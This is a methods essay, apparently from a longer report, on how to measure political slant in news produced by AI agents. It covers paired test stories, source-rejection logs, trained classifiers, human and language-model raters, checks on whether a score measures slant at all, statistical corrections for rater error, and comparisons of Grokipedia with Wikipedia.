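To test an agent, a researcher can write a conservative and a progressive version of the same campaign announcement and insert each into the same saved feed in separate runs. A human journalist who received both versions would become suspicious, but an agent with no memory between runs can judge each without knowing about the other. The researcher can then compare the agent's two decisions on each announcement. Only the announcements on which the decisions differ give information about bias.

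Suppose an agent is shown a progressive and a conservative version of each of 500 announcements. It selects only the progressive version of 14, only the conservative version of 6, and both or neither version of the other 480. An even-handed agent would split those 20 announcements at least this unevenly about 12 percent of the time, so the result is not enough to show bias.

The other stories in the feed also affect whether an agent selects a story. If an agent reviews candidates in batches, as RuntimeWire's does, a campaign announcement might pass on a slow day but fail on a busy one. Both versions of the announcement should appear in the same position among the same competing stories, and the test should cover many such batches. It should also run on a copy of the system, because a live one might publish news about a fictional candidate.

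Even a complete log omits stories that none of the agent's sources carried and stories that the software discarded before the model saw them. Redazione Zero, for example, bans crime reporting, but a log of its model's decisions could look balanced on crime despite the ban. Finding such gaps requires an outside list of events, such as official statistics or another news service's headlines.

### How the agent's design affects its sources

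In *Robo-Reporters*, Kraishan, Jitkajornwanich and Kee (2026) show how much the software around a model can affect source selection, and how often it leaves no record. They built four agents on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4, with the same search tools. Each agent attempted 50 journalism tasks once each, from checking a claim to investigating conflicts of interest, for 200 runs in all.

| Design | How it works | Accuracy | Sources cited per task | Different websites cited | Share of citations to Wikipedia |
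|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One model plans, searches and writes | 75.5% | 4.2 | 139 | 10.4% |
| Chain (LangChain) | Five fixed stages in order | 76.9% | 3.0 | 104 | 16.1% |
| Team (CrewAI) | A researcher, a writer and an editor | 84.7% | 2.5 | 94 | 20.2% |
| Loop (AutoGPT) | Repeats until it judges the result good enough | 70.6% | 3.5 | 117 | 20.3% |

The team design had the highest accuracy, but the differences in accuracy between designs were not statistically significant ($p=0.066$). The designs' source lists differed noticeably even though the model was the same, so testing the model alone would not show which sources an agent newsroom uses.

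Only the single agent kept a record of the sources it consulted and then rejected. On average it found 15.0 sources per task, read 6.8 in full and cited 4.2, a rejection rate of 71.7 percent. The other three designs used ready-made software that ran searches without logging them, so nobody can calculate their rejection rates.

The single agent dropped more than half of its sources before reading their full text. At that point an agent has little to judge by besides a title, a short extract and the site's name. If the model has preferences among outlets like those that Khan and colleagues found, they could have the most influence at this stage. The agent cited 64 percent of the high-authority sources it consulted, 42 percent of general news sources and 18 percent of personal blogs.

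The study did not measure ideology. An agent could reject 71.7 percent of sources without any slant, if it rejected left- and right-leaning sources equally often. The study's closest measure of political balance was whether articles acknowledged alternative perspectives. Between 2 and 12 percent did, depending on the design.

Adding a measure of slant would be simple. Give every source a political leaning score, and subtract the average for the sources the agent consulted from the average for those it cited:

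$$\text{slant from filtering}=\bar{x}_{\text{cited}}-\bar{x}_{\text{consulted}}$$

If the consulted sources average −0.10 and the cited ones −0.25, the search results already leaned left and the agent's filtering moved the average another 0.15 to the left. One article, with about four citations, is too few to measure this reliably. If leanings have a standard deviation of 0.4 and citations are independent, the standard error of the cited average is about 0.2 for one article and 0.03 for 50. An operator who uses one of the ready-made designs would first have to add the missing log.

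## Using trained classifiers, human readers and language models as raters

An article can lean without using any listed phrase or citing a think tank. The lean may come from which fact opens the story, or from how much doubt the writer casts on each side's claims. To capture this, researchers have whole articles rated by a classifier trained on articles whose political side is known, by paid readers, or by a language model. The evidence on these raters comes from newspapers, chatbot answers, articles that models wrote on request and summaries made by web browsers, not from a working newsroom run by AI agents.

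### Trained classifiers

A classifier is a program that learns from labeled examples how to sort new ones. Levi Boxell, Jacob Conway and Nicolas Longuet-Marx built one for *Journalist Ideology and the Production of News*, which follows journalists as they move between newspapers. They collected links from more than 1,800 politicians' Twitter accounts, downloaded a random sample of the pages, and removed those that were very short, had no author or were not news. This left 182,538 articles, 128,105 shared by Democrats and 54,433 by Republicans. They labeled each article with the party of the politician who shared it, so nobody had to read the articles.

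The starting point was RoBERTa, a language model whose developers had trained it to fill in hidden words from the words on both sides. Boxell and colleagues trained it further to predict the sharer's party. Democrats had shared 70 percent of the articles, so a program that always answered "Democrat" would have been right 70 percent of the time. To prevent this, the researchers gave the two parties equal total weight in every month. They also judged the result by balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates for the two parties:

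$$\text{balanced accuracy}=\frac12\left(\frac{\text{Democratic articles labeled correctly}}{\text{all Democratic articles}}+\frac{\text{Republican articles labeled correctly}}{\text{all Republican articles}}\right)$$

Always answering "Democrat" scores 50 percent on this measure. The classifier scored 82 percent on articles held back from training. (The researchers also used those articles to decide which version of the classifier to keep, so the figure is probably a little optimistic.)

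Predicting who tweets an article is only useful if the prediction reflects how the article reads, so Boxell and colleagues compared the classifier with human ratings of articles from 2013. They also trained two simpler programs on the same tweeted articles, one of which was a phrase-based model like Gentzkow and colleagues'. All three agreed with the human ratings to some extent, and the RoBERTa classifier agreed most. When it divided the articles into a more Democratic half and a more Republican half, it put over 70 percent of the clearly partisan ones on the correct side, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

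A classifier can learn to recognize outlets instead of slant. If Republicans often share Fox News, quirks of Fox's house style will help predict the label. Boxell and colleagues tested for this by training on some outlets and testing on others. Balanced accuracy averaged 76.9 percent, compared with 83.1 percent when the same outlets appeared in both sets. The difference was not statistically significant with only five splits of the data, but a drop of that size is plausible. An agent newsroom is always an unseen outlet, and the training data may also lack text from its kind of writer. I would be surprised if accuracy on its articles were above 77 percent.

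The label also records who shared an article rather than how the article leans. Democrats may share more reports about mass shootings than Republicans do, even when the reports are neutral. An agent that covers many shootings would then look Democratic unless the researcher compares it with other coverage of the same events. RoBERTa also processes only the first 512 tokens of an article, or roughly 400 words. If an agent habitually puts the other party's reply in the last paragraph, the classifier will rate a long article without taking the reply into account.

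Most of the work comes at the beginning, in collecting and cleaning the training articles. After that, rating takes little enough effort that Boxell and colleagues could score more than nine million newspaper articles. A saved classifier also gives the same text the same score every time, which suits a study that tracks an agent for years. But it becomes outdated, as a phrase list does, and the politicians here came from a list released in 2019.

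### Human readers

The human ratings in that comparison came from Budak, Goel and Rao (2016), who hired workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, to rate more than 10,000 political articles from 15 popular outlets. As Boxell and colleagues describe the data, each worker rated on five-point scales how favorable the article was to the Republican Party and, separately, to the Democratic Party. The slant score is the Republican rating minus the Democratic rating, so an article rated 4 for Republicans and 2 for Democrats scores +2. An article that is harsh on both parties and rated 1 for each scores 0, but the separate ratings still distinguish it from one that criticizes neither.

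Each article had two readers, only one of whom saw the outlet's name. The slant score uses the answers of the reader who didn't, because someone who sees "Fox News" above a story may rate Fox's reputation instead of the text. A study of agent newsrooms should also hide the byline and any AI label, since readers may have opinions about machine-written news. Showing these details to a second group is still worthwhile, because the difference between the two groups' ratings estimates how much of an outlet's perceived slant comes from its reputation.

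If two readers each rated all 1,627 articles that RuntimeWire published in 11 weeks, at five minutes per article, they would need about 270 hours in total. A random sample would be enough to estimate average slant, but not to study many topics separately.

Readers also disagree. Researchers often report their agreement as Cohen's kappa, which allows for matches that occur by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

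Here $p_o$ is the share of cases in which two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means the raters agree no more often than chance would predict, and 1 means they always agree. In *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* (Banik, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), three researchers labeled headlines and Facebook posts about the Israel–Palestine conflict. Their kappa was only 0.65 to 0.68, even with written guidelines and weekly meetings. We can't expect any rater to match human labels much better than people match one another.

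Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) had a much larger group of untrained readers rate chatbots. According to Harrison, they put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that 10,007 Americans made 180,126 evaluations, about 18 each, comparing pairs of answers without knowing which models wrote them. On 18 of the 30 questions, readers perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. They rated Google's Gemini models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. A simple instruction to be neutral reduced the perceived slant, particularly among Republicans.

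The sample is large enough to give a reliable picture of what Americans perceived in 2025. But the readers were judging answers to political questions, which invite more opinion than a report on a council vote. Perceived slant also depends on the reader. Suppose Democrats give an article an average of 0 and Republicans give it −0.6. A panel split evenly between the parties would score it −0.3, and one that was two-thirds Democratic would score it −0.2. Studies should therefore report each party's average rating as well as the overall average.

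People are the best judges of how an article comes across, but like classifiers and language models, they can judge only what the article includes.

### Language models as raters

A language model needs only a prompt and a small payment per article to act as a rater, with no training set or panel of readers. Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) tested how well nine models rate slant in *Left, Right, or Center?* They used 12,000 news articles, with equal numbers labeled left, center and right in a dataset based on AllSides ratings. Each model received the title, the text and a few worked examples, and had to answer with one label.

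Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate at 48.0 percent, followed by GPT-5 at 47.5 percent, while Ministral 3, a smaller open model, scored 33.5 percent. Because the three labels were equally common, chance agreement is one-third whatever mix of answers a model gives. Claude's kappa is therefore $(0.480-0.333)/(1-0.333)\approx 0.22$, about a fifth of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

The commercial models labeled too many articles "center". If a rater makes this mistake equally often with left- and right-leaning articles, outlets will look more alike than they are. A majority vote among several models will not necessarily help, because the commercial models other than DeepSeek gave largely the same ratings and the vote would keep their shared errors.

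The labels may be partly responsible for the low scores. *Quantifying Generative Media Bias with a Corpus of Real-world and Generated News* (Trhlik and Stenetorp, 2024) says the dataset was labeled article by article, but *Measuring and Mitigating Media Outlet Name Bias in Large Language Models* (Park and Kim, 2025) says the labels were assigned by outlet. If the labels mostly follow the outlet, a plain storm report from a right-leaning newspaper is labeled "right", and a model that sensibly answers "center" is marked wrong. The 48 percent would then understate how well Claude judges the slant of articles.

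Quotations cause errors that are harder to attribute to the labels. In the study of Israel–Palestine posts, Banik and colleagues found a kappa of 0.338 between GPT-5 and the human labels, about half the agreement among the human annotators. Models often mistook a quoted speaker's view for the author's and relied too much on positive and negative words. An agent that accurately quotes an angry senator could therefore receive a high slant score because of the senator's anger. Giving the models definitions of the labels improved agreement substantially.

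Language models used as raters need to be blinded to the outlet's name as much as people do. Park and Kim gave six models the same articles with and without an outlet's name, and coded the answers as −1 for left, 0 for center and +1 for right. The ratings moved toward the named outlet's known leaning, and moved most for articles with little slant of their own. In a test with fictitious names assembled from parts of real ones, right-sounding names moved Qwen-2.5's average rating 0.445 to the right and left-sounding names moved it 0.280 to the left. Adding "Patriot" or "Progress" to an agent newsroom's name could therefore change the score its articles get.

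Rating an outlet by name is a different task, and models appear to do it much better. In *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026) had three open models rate 47 American and German outlets. The ratings agreed closely with those of experts at Media Bias/Fact Check, and for American outlets they were closer to center-left readers' perceptions than to other groups'. But the models may have been recalling published ratings. OpenAI's GPT-OSS named one of the rating sources in 1.8 percent of its explanations. A new agent newsroom would have no published ratings for a model to recall, so these results are weak evidence of how well a model would rate one.

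A model should not rate its own writing. Trhlik and Stenetorp found that each model they used as a rater rated its own articles as more biased than generated articles generally, in the same direction. The choice of rater can thus create a difference in measured slant between two outlets that use different underlying models.

### Weak writing or weak rating

In a second experiment, Kennedy and colleagues asked the models to summarize 1,000 articles in several ways, including with left-leaning and right-leaning framings. Gemini 3 Pro then labeled every summary. The table shows the share of summaries from each of the five commercial models that received the intended label.

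| Model that wrote the summary | Left-leaning summaries labeled "left" | Right-leaning summaries labeled "right" |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 95.3% | 83.4% |
| GPT-5 | 88.8% | 60.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.5% | 61.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 64.4% | 52.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.9% | 32.4% |

Gemini labeled most of the remaining summaries "center" and rarely chose the opposite side. The gap between the columns could mean that models write weaker right-leaning text, or that Gemini is worse at recognizing it. If a share $w$ of the summaries really leans right and the rater recognizes a share $r$ of those, it will label about $w\times r$ of all the summaries "right". With only one rater's labels, we can't tell whether Claude's 61 percent comes from $w=0.61$ and $r=1$, from $w=1$ and $r=0.61$, or from 0.78 for each.

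Grok's result suggests that the models that wrote the summaries were at least partly responsible, because Gemini could recognize right-leaning summaries when Grok wrote them. Trhlik and Stenetorp's older experiment also suggests this, because prompts for right-wing articles had less effect than prompts for left-wing ones even when trained classifiers did the rating.

There is also evidence that the raters are at fault. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) found in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* that models correctly identified 19.2 percent of far-left news content but only 2.0 percent of far-right content, and often called neutral articles left-leaning. Both explanations are probably partly true. Having readers from both parties rate the same summaries, without knowing the instructions that produced them, would show how much each contributes.

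A rater that recognizes one side's slant more reliably than the other's can make a balanced agent look slanted. Suppose an agent publishes 100 articles that lean left and 100 that lean right, and the rater recognizes 85 of the left-leaning articles but only 61 of the right-leaning ones, labeling the rest "center". The agent will appear to publish 39 percent more left-leaning articles than right-leaning ones. Correcting the count requires estimating the rater's error rate on each side from a sample of articles labeled by humans.

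### What raters have found in generated news

Trhlik and Stenetorp compared generated articles with human-written ones on the same subjects. They took 2,100 newspaper articles, 300 in each of seven categories from politics to sport, and gave nine models the journalists' short summaries of these articles. Each model wrote three articles of about 250 words from every summary: one with no political instruction, one left-wing and one right-wing. This produced 56,700 articles.

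Two trained classifiers estimated the probabilities that an article was right-wing and left-wing. The researchers subtracted one from the other and measured the shift from the human original:

$$\Delta=(P_{\text{right}}-P_{\text{left}})_{\text{generated}}-(P_{\text{right}}-P_{\text{left}})_{\text{human}}$$

If the human article scores +0.10 and the generated one −0.20, the shift is −0.30, to the left. One classifier tended to err toward the left and the other toward the right, so the researchers averaged their scores. Subtracting the human article's score also removes any error that is the same for human and generated text, but not an error caused by the style of AI writing.

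Chat models shifted left on average even without a political instruction, and GPT-4 shifted furthest. Models without post-training stayed closer to the human articles. Language models used as raters produced broadly similar results. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the sizes of the shifts are out of date, but the paired design remains useful.

In a later experiment, *Fair or Framed?* (Yoo and Shin, 2025) gave seven models ten invented interview statements to quote on each of 31 political topics, varying the ratio of left- to right-leaning speakers from 1:9 to 9:1. The models wrote 10,850 articles, and GPT-4o rated their headlines, quotations and overall narratives. Even when the speakers were evenly split, an average of only 11 percent of articles were neutral.

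That figure may reflect the prompt, which described the model as a journalist with no obligation to be neutral. Yoo and Shin argue that the prompt did not cause the bias, because the articles were not split evenly between left, neutral and right and the models differed from one another. But all the models had the same prompt, which could have made every one of them less neutral despite their differences.

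The direction of the slant is more informative, since the permission applied equally to both sides. A distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 wrote left-leaning articles 62 percent of the time, while GPT-4o wrote right-leaning ones 47 percent of the time. Yet when GPT-4o earlier had to choose between paired political statements, it picked the left-leaning one 98 percent of the time. An operator who chose a model by its stated opinions could have misjudged the slant of its articles.

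The most worrying result is that 33 to 38 percent of quotations, depending on the model, made the speaker appear to hold the opposite view, even though the prompt forbade distortion. DeepSeek's model turned right-leaning speakers into left-leaning ones in 67 percent of these reversals, while GPT-4o's reversals were split almost evenly between the two directions. Two people checked the rater on 150 articles and agreed with it almost perfectly, but all 150 were about immigration and came from one model, so the check is weaker evidence for the other 30 topics. In a working agent, software can catch some of these distorted quotations without a slant rater by comparing every quotation with the saved source and flagging those that do not match.

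Summaries gave a more reassuring result. Xia and colleagues, whose study of AI browsers appeared in July 2026, used GPT-5.2 to rate articles and their summaries from −2 (far left) to +2 (far right). The prompt told it to ignore views that the author merely quoted. As described earlier, the browsers toned down roughly three in ten slanted articles and kept almost all neutral ones neutral. The totals reveal more about the differences between browsers:

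| Text | Left-leaning | Center | Right-leaning | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original articles | 2,919 | 8,381 | 2,477 | −0.019 |
| Edge summaries | 2,182 | 10,303 | 1,292 | −0.063 |
| Chrome summaries | 2,294 | 9,350 | 2,133 | −0.007 |
| Comet summaries | 2,666 | 8,642 | 2,469 | −0.004 |

Edge reduced the number of slanted texts by 36 percent, Chrome by 18 percent and Comet by only 5 percent. Comet toned down about a fifth of slanted articles, but its summaries of other articles moved away from the center and nearly canceled the effect. Some of that movement may be rating error. A rater that is inconsistent on borderline texts will label some articles slanted and their summaries neutral, and do the reverse for others, even when the slant has not changed. The total number of slanted texts is less sensitive to this error than the share of slanted articles that became neutral.

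The researchers checked GPT-5.2 against human annotators on only 25 articles and their 75 summaries. It matched a human annotator's ideological label 80 percent of the time, about as often as two annotators matched each other. However, 61 percent of the articles in the full study were rated "center", so a rater that always gave that answer might have scored around 60 percent. The researchers also dropped Breitbart and ZeroHedge because the browsers consistently declined to summarize them, so the study does not cover some of the most partisan material an agent might find.

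### Why the results point in different directions

Summaries can become more neutral overall while their average moves left, as Edge's did when it removed 48 percent of the right-leaning labels and 25 percent of the left-leaning ones. Xia and colleagues mainly measured distance from the center, whereas Trhlik and Stenetorp measured movement along the left-right scale. Yoo and Shin counted left, neutral and right articles but had no human article for comparison.

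The tasks also left the models with different amounts to invent:

| Study | What the model received | What it produced | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trhlik and Stenetorp | A summary of at most 500 characters | An article of about 250 words | The human article |
| Yoo and Shin | Ten statements and permission to take sides | An article quoting the speakers | The mix of opinions supplied |
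| Xia and colleagues | A complete news article | A shorter summary | The article itself |

When a model expands a short summary, it has to add background, emphasis and sometimes facts, and its own tendencies can affect all of them. Shortening a complete article mostly requires choosing what to cut, and loaded adjectives are easy to cut. This difference probably explains much of the contrast, but the studies also used different models and raters, so its exact contribution is unknown.

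Shortening does not always make text more neutral in other respects. *Frame In, Frame Out* (2025) tested news summaries from 27 systems and found that several large models used framing more often than human writers did, including on health and science. Framing presents a subject in a way that emphasizes one interpretation, which need not favor a party. A summary could drop an article's partisan adjectives and still present a budget vote as a personal feud.

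Agent newsrooms do both kinds of work. Writing a Daily News article from a full meeting transcript resembles the browsers' task, while building a story from one post on X is closer to Trhlik and Stenetorp's experiment. The same outlet could therefore look neutral on council meetings and slanted on breaking news. An operator could test this by giving one agent the full documents for an event in some runs and only a short alert in others, then having the same blinded raters score both sets of articles.

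## Checking that the score measures slant

Researchers have tested most slant measures on human-written text. An agent's articles may differ from newspaper stories in length, formality and subject, so a score that tracks slant well in newspapers may partly track those differences when applied to an agent's work. A score's validity is the degree to which it measures slant and not something else. A score can be consistent without being valid. For example, a saved classifier gives an article the same score every time, even if that score depends mostly on sentence length.

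Most of what can go wrong fits into one equation. Let $s_i$ be the true slant of article $i$, $z_i$ some other property, such as how hard the article is to read, and $\varepsilon_i$ random error:

$$\text{score}_i=\lambda s_i+\gamma z_i+\varepsilon_i$$

A good measure has a large $\lambda$, so it responds strongly to slant, and a $\gamma$ near zero, so the other property, $z$, hardly affects it. Averaging over many articles removes the random error but leaves $\gamma z$ in place. That term nearly cancels when comparing two newspapers, because both are about equally hard to read.

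The effect of reading level on a slant score may not cancel out when one of the texts being compared is written by a machine. *Selective divergence between Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles* (Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared Wikipedia with Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that the AI company xAI produces with its Grok model. Where the two texts diverged, Grokipedia's had an average reading level of grade 16.9, against 10.9 for Wikipedia's. If each grade moved a slant score 0.02 to the left, Grokipedia would score 0.12 further left than Wikipedia even if the two were equally slanted.

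The value of $\lambda$ can change too. *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts* (2025) found that classifiers lost at least 7 percent of their accuracy on kinds of text missing from their training data. It cites an earlier study by Cohen and Ruths, whose classifiers were right more than 90 percent of the time on tweets by politicians and politically vocal users but barely 65 percent of the time on those by ordinary users.

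Five checks can catch these problems. The evidence for them comes from news summaries, chatbot answers and encyclopedia articles, not from a working agent newsroom.

### Telling the agent to lean

A slant score should change when the slant of the articles changes. To test this, a researcher can run an agent on the same saved feed under three charters: its usual charter, one with instructions to favor the left, and one with instructions to favor the right. If the measure works, the three sets of articles will score in the expected order, with gaps much larger than the differences between repeated runs under one charter. If all three sets score about the same, a score near zero under the usual charter isn't evidence of neutrality, because deliberately partisan articles would also score near zero.

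Partial failure is more likely. Suppose the left-leaning charter scores −0.35, the usual one −0.10 and the right-leaning one −0.05. Either the writing or the rating could be at fault, as with the right-leaning summaries in Kennedy and colleagues' experiment. The quickest way to find out is to have people read a few dozen articles from each charter without knowing which charter produced them.

Blunt instructions also make the test too easy. An agent told to favor the right may write something like a campaign leaflet, and a measure that detects such obvious slant could still miss a steady preference for business sources. A second round should therefore use mild charters, such as one that requires a quote from a business group in every story about regulation. A study can't rule out slant that is too small for its measure to detect.

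### Changing the style but not the slant

The opposite test changes something that should not affect the score. To vary length, the researcher can add a paragraph of neutral background. To vary formality, they can change "kids" to "children" and "didn't" to "did not". To test topic, they can score stories about road closures, storms and match results, which have little political content, and check whether some subjects score further left than others. A person or a simple program should make the edits, since a language model asked for more formal prose might also change the slant.

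The size of any shift in the score is easiest to judge against the gap between charters in the first test. If the left- and right-leaning charters score 0.40 apart and formal wording alone moves articles 0.08 to the left, style can cause a shift a fifth the size of that gap, and a formal but neutral agent will look left-leaning. The phrase index has this weakness when an agent always writes "estate tax".

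Spelling and punctuation can change a bias rating. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) tested how typos, informal spelling and broken punctuation affect the amount of social bias, such as gender or religious bias, that language models report in a text. All four models reported more bias in the noisy text. Their ratings depended on spelling and punctuation, even if the noise exposed bias they had overlooked before. If slant raters behave the same way, comparing an agent's clean copy with a volunteer-run town blog with typos will make the blog look more slanted than it is.

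The author label on a text should not affect its score either. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) found that model judges changed their scores for a text when the label naming its author changed, whether a person or a model had written it. The direction of the change varied: Claude scored one text higher when the label named a rival model, while Gemini scored a different text lower. No single correction can remove this effect, so evaluators have to remove the labels before rating.

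Koch and Posztos (2026) in effect ran this check in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, using 98,013 biographies of well-known people. For each sentence, their classifier estimated the probability that the author supports conservatives and the probability that the author supports liberals. An article's lean is the average of the first minus the average of the second. Grokipedia's lean differed from Wikipedia's by only 0.002 on average. If the classifier had mistaken Grok's general style for conservative writing, Grokipedia's biographies of athletes and painters would also have scored further right than Wikipedia's.

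### Comparing independent measures

Two measures of the same kind of slant should rank outlets similarly, but noise limits how similarly. Let $\rho$ be the correlation that two measures would have without noise, and let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the shares of variation in each that are not noise. The correlation to expect is

$$\rho\sqrt{r_1 r_2}$$

If a phrase index has reliability $r_1=0.37$ and a rater has reliability $r_2=0.60$, their scores would correlate at only 0.47 even if both measured exactly the same thing. An observed correlation of 0.4 would therefore be close to the maximum for this pair, but between two precise measures it would suggest that they measure different things.

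Agreement between measures of slant is weak evidence that they are right if they share errors. Two language models that learned from similar text may both treat formal prose as left-leaning. A phrase count, a trained classifier and a panel of readers have less in common. Koch and Posztos checked their classifier against a count of the partisan phrases that Gentzkow and colleagues had found in Congress. Republican phrases were more frequent in Grokipedia's biographies of Republicans than in Wikipedia's, but not in its biographies of Democrats, and the classifier had found the same pattern. These two methods are still not fully independent, because a biography that spends longer on a senator's tax votes will probably score as more Republican on both, even if it takes no side on taxes.

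A slant score should also correlate only weakly with things that are not slant. If a rater's scores correlate at 0.3 with the phrase index and at 0.6 with sentence length, the rater is probably measuring style. Disagreement between slant measures is less worrying when they cover different forms of slant. An agent can use neutral wording but quote mostly one side, so a phrase count and a source count may differ and both be right.

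### Comparing the rater's errors on human and machine text

A rater can pass all of these tests and still give a false result, if it makes more mistakes on one kind of text than on the other. Take an invented case in which a newspaper archive and an agent's archive are equally slanted:

| | Human text | Machine text |
|---|---|---|
| Articles that really lean left | 30% | 30% |
| Share of those that the rater finds | 60% | 40% |
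| Share of the rest that it wrongly flags | 10% | 5% |
| Share that the rater reports as left-leaning | 25% | 15.5% |

The reported share of left-leaning articles is $0.30\times 60+0.70\times 10=25$ percent for human text and $0.30\times 40+0.70\times 5=15.5$ percent for machine text. This 9.5-point gap is entirely rater error, but it makes the agent seem to publish a far smaller share of left-leaning articles than the newspaper. Collecting more articles would only make the gap look more certain.

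A hand-labeled sample can correct this. Say people label a random 200 of the agent's articles and find that 60 lean left. The rater had flagged 24 of those 60 and 7 of the other 140, which gives a hit rate $h$ of 40 percent and a false alarm rate $f$ of 5 percent. If $p$ is the share that the rater reports for the whole archive, the corrected share is

$$\hat\theta=\frac{p-f}{h-f}$$

For machine text this is $(0.155-0.05)/(0.40-0.05)=0.30$. For human text, with its own error rates, it is $(0.25-0.10)/(0.60-0.10)=0.30$. The gap disappears.

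The researcher has to label articles from both the newspapers and the agent, because error rates can differ between them. Suppose the researcher labels only newspaper articles and applies the resulting error rates to the agent too. The agent's corrected share becomes $(0.155-0.10)/0.50=0.11$, and the false gap grows from 9.5 points without correction to 19 points with it.

The formula comes from medical screening, where a test also misses some cases and raises some false alarms. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapted it to language models that judge other models' answers. In simulations, the usual margin of error around a model's raw count almost never contained the true value. Their corrected interval contained it about 95 percent of the time, as it should. It allows for the limited number of hand labels as well as the number of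 rated articles. Leaving out small-sample adjustments, the variance is

$$\frac{1}{(h-f)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{(1-\hat\theta)^2 f(1-f)}{m_0}+\frac{\hat\theta^2 h(1-h)}{m_1}\right]$$

where $n$ is the number of rated articles, $m_1$ the number that people labeled as left-leaning and $m_0$ the number they labeled as anything else. The factor in front shows why a weak rater is expensive. On machine text $h-f$ is only 0.35, which multiplies the variance by about eight.

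With 10,000 rated articles and 200 hand labels in each archive, the corrected shares are 30 percent ±10 points for human text and 30 percent ±13 points for machine text, so the gap between them is zero ±17 points. The hand labels alone give a gap of zero ±9 points, so it would be better to ignore this rater's 20,000 ratings and count the labels.

Lee and colleagues worked out a condition for when a rater is accurate enough to be worth correcting. If 30 percent of articles lean left and the rater is equally accurate on those and the rest, it must be about 87 percent accurate. None of the seven models they tested met the condition on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers, although GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark. Rating slant is probably one of the harder tasks, because people often disagree about it.

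A simpler correction makes better use of a weak rater. In the hand-labeled sample of machine text, people labeled 30 percent of articles left-leaning and the rater labeled 15.5 percent, so the researcher adds the difference of 14.5 points to the rater's figure for the whole archive. The margin of error is about ±6 points instead of ±13. But this correction assumes that the mix of articles stays the same. If half of the agent's articles lean left during an election, the rater will label 22.5 percent left-leaning, and adding 14.5 points gives 37 percent, while the ratio formula gives the correct 50 percent. The simple correction is therefore better for a single archive with a random sample drawn from it, and the ratio formula is better for tracking an outlet over time.

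Both corrections work only if the rater keeps making the same kinds of mistakes, which may not hold after an operator changes the underlying model. The only real protection is to hand-label a fresh sample after each change. Both corrections also treat the human labels as correct, so any slant the labelers share carries over into the corrected figure.

Xia and colleagues did check a rater on both kinds of text. Besides GPT-5.2, they used a classifier trained on 1,450 hand-labeled news articles, and one of the original labelers checked its output on 25 articles and their 75 AI summaries. The classifier was right 89 to 99 percent of the time, depending on the property. More researchers should do this, but 75 summaries are too few to estimate error rates for each political side. If 15 of them leaned left, the margin of error on the hit rate would be about ±25 points, wider than the gap between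 60 and 40 percent in the example.

### Asking readers

A score can pass every statistical test and still measure something that readers do not notice. To check for this, the researcher can show people pairs of articles on the same event, without bylines or scores, and ask which one leans further left. Readers should split about evenly when the two scores are nearly equal, and more of them should pick the article with the further-left score as the gap grows. If readers split evenly on pairs with very different scores, either the measure is wrong or the slant is too subtle to see in a single article. With 300 pairs, the margin of error is about ±6 percentage points.

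Labelers should not see the model's verdict before giving their own. *The explanation makes sense* (2026) studied how a model's explanations affect people's confidence and interpretation when they classify news bias with the model. Labels from people who have just read a persuasive explanation are of little use for checking the model that wrote it. Asking people to review a classifier's finished output carries a similar risk.

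Readers may also absorb a slant without being able to identify it. In *To wiki, perchance to groki*, Bayer and Mitchsavl cite an experiment by Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) in which people read about two historical strikes, either on Wikipedia or in factually accurate GPT-4o summaries. Those who read the default summaries came away with more liberal opinions. Summaries deliberately given a liberal framing moved readers of every ideology to the left, while a conservative framing mainly moved conservatives.

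Opinion change is a useful additional check but a poor substitute for a slant score. A balanced article can change readers' opinions if it contains a surprising fact. And if conservative framing persuades fewer people, a measure based on persuasion would rate a right-leaning article as less slanted than an equally one-sided left-leaning one.

### Grokipedia as a test case

Grokipedia illustrates these problems well, although it is an encyclopedia rather than a news outlet. xAI launched it in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles and presented it as a less biased alternative to Wikipedia. Nearly every article has a human-written counterpart on the same subject, and several research teams have scored the same corpus in different ways.

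Mohammadi and Yasseri compared 17,790 of Wikipedia's most-edited articles with their Grokipedia counterparts, scoring each article by the average political rating of the news outlets it cited. In about a third of the pairs, the two texts were nearly the same and their sources barely differed. In the other 11,701 pairs, Grokipedia's sources were further right on average, although many individual Grokipedia articles cited sources further left than Wikipedia's.

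*Is Grokipedia Right-Leaning?* (Eibl, Coppolillo and colleagues, 2026) scored sentences from articles on six divisive American topics, including abortion and gun control, using a classifier trained on about 360,000 newspaper articles. Most pages on both Wikipedia and Grokipedia leaned left, but Grokipedia was further right on all six topics. Its average was slightly right of the middle on gun control and cannabis.

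In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) used four language models to judge whether each encyclopedia's articles on 1,394 members of governments around the world were biased for or against their subjects. The models rated 39 percent of Grokipedia's articles and 29.7 percent of Wikipedia's as biased. Grokipedia's articles were more favorable to politicians from economically right-wing parties, while Wikipedia's were more favorable to those from parties that support gay rights.

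In *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*, Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026) looked for language of praise and conflict in opening sections and found the two encyclopedias broadly similar, with some shifts on particular topics. Koch and Posztos compared biographies of 1,614 American politicians and found that Grokipedia moved the biographies of nine in ten Republicans to the right, but those of only about half of Democrats.

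| Study | What it scored | Grokipedia compared with Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Mohammadi and Yasseri | Ratings of cited news outlets | Further right where the texts diverge |
| Eibl and colleagues | Sentences, with a newspaper classifier | Further right on six topics |
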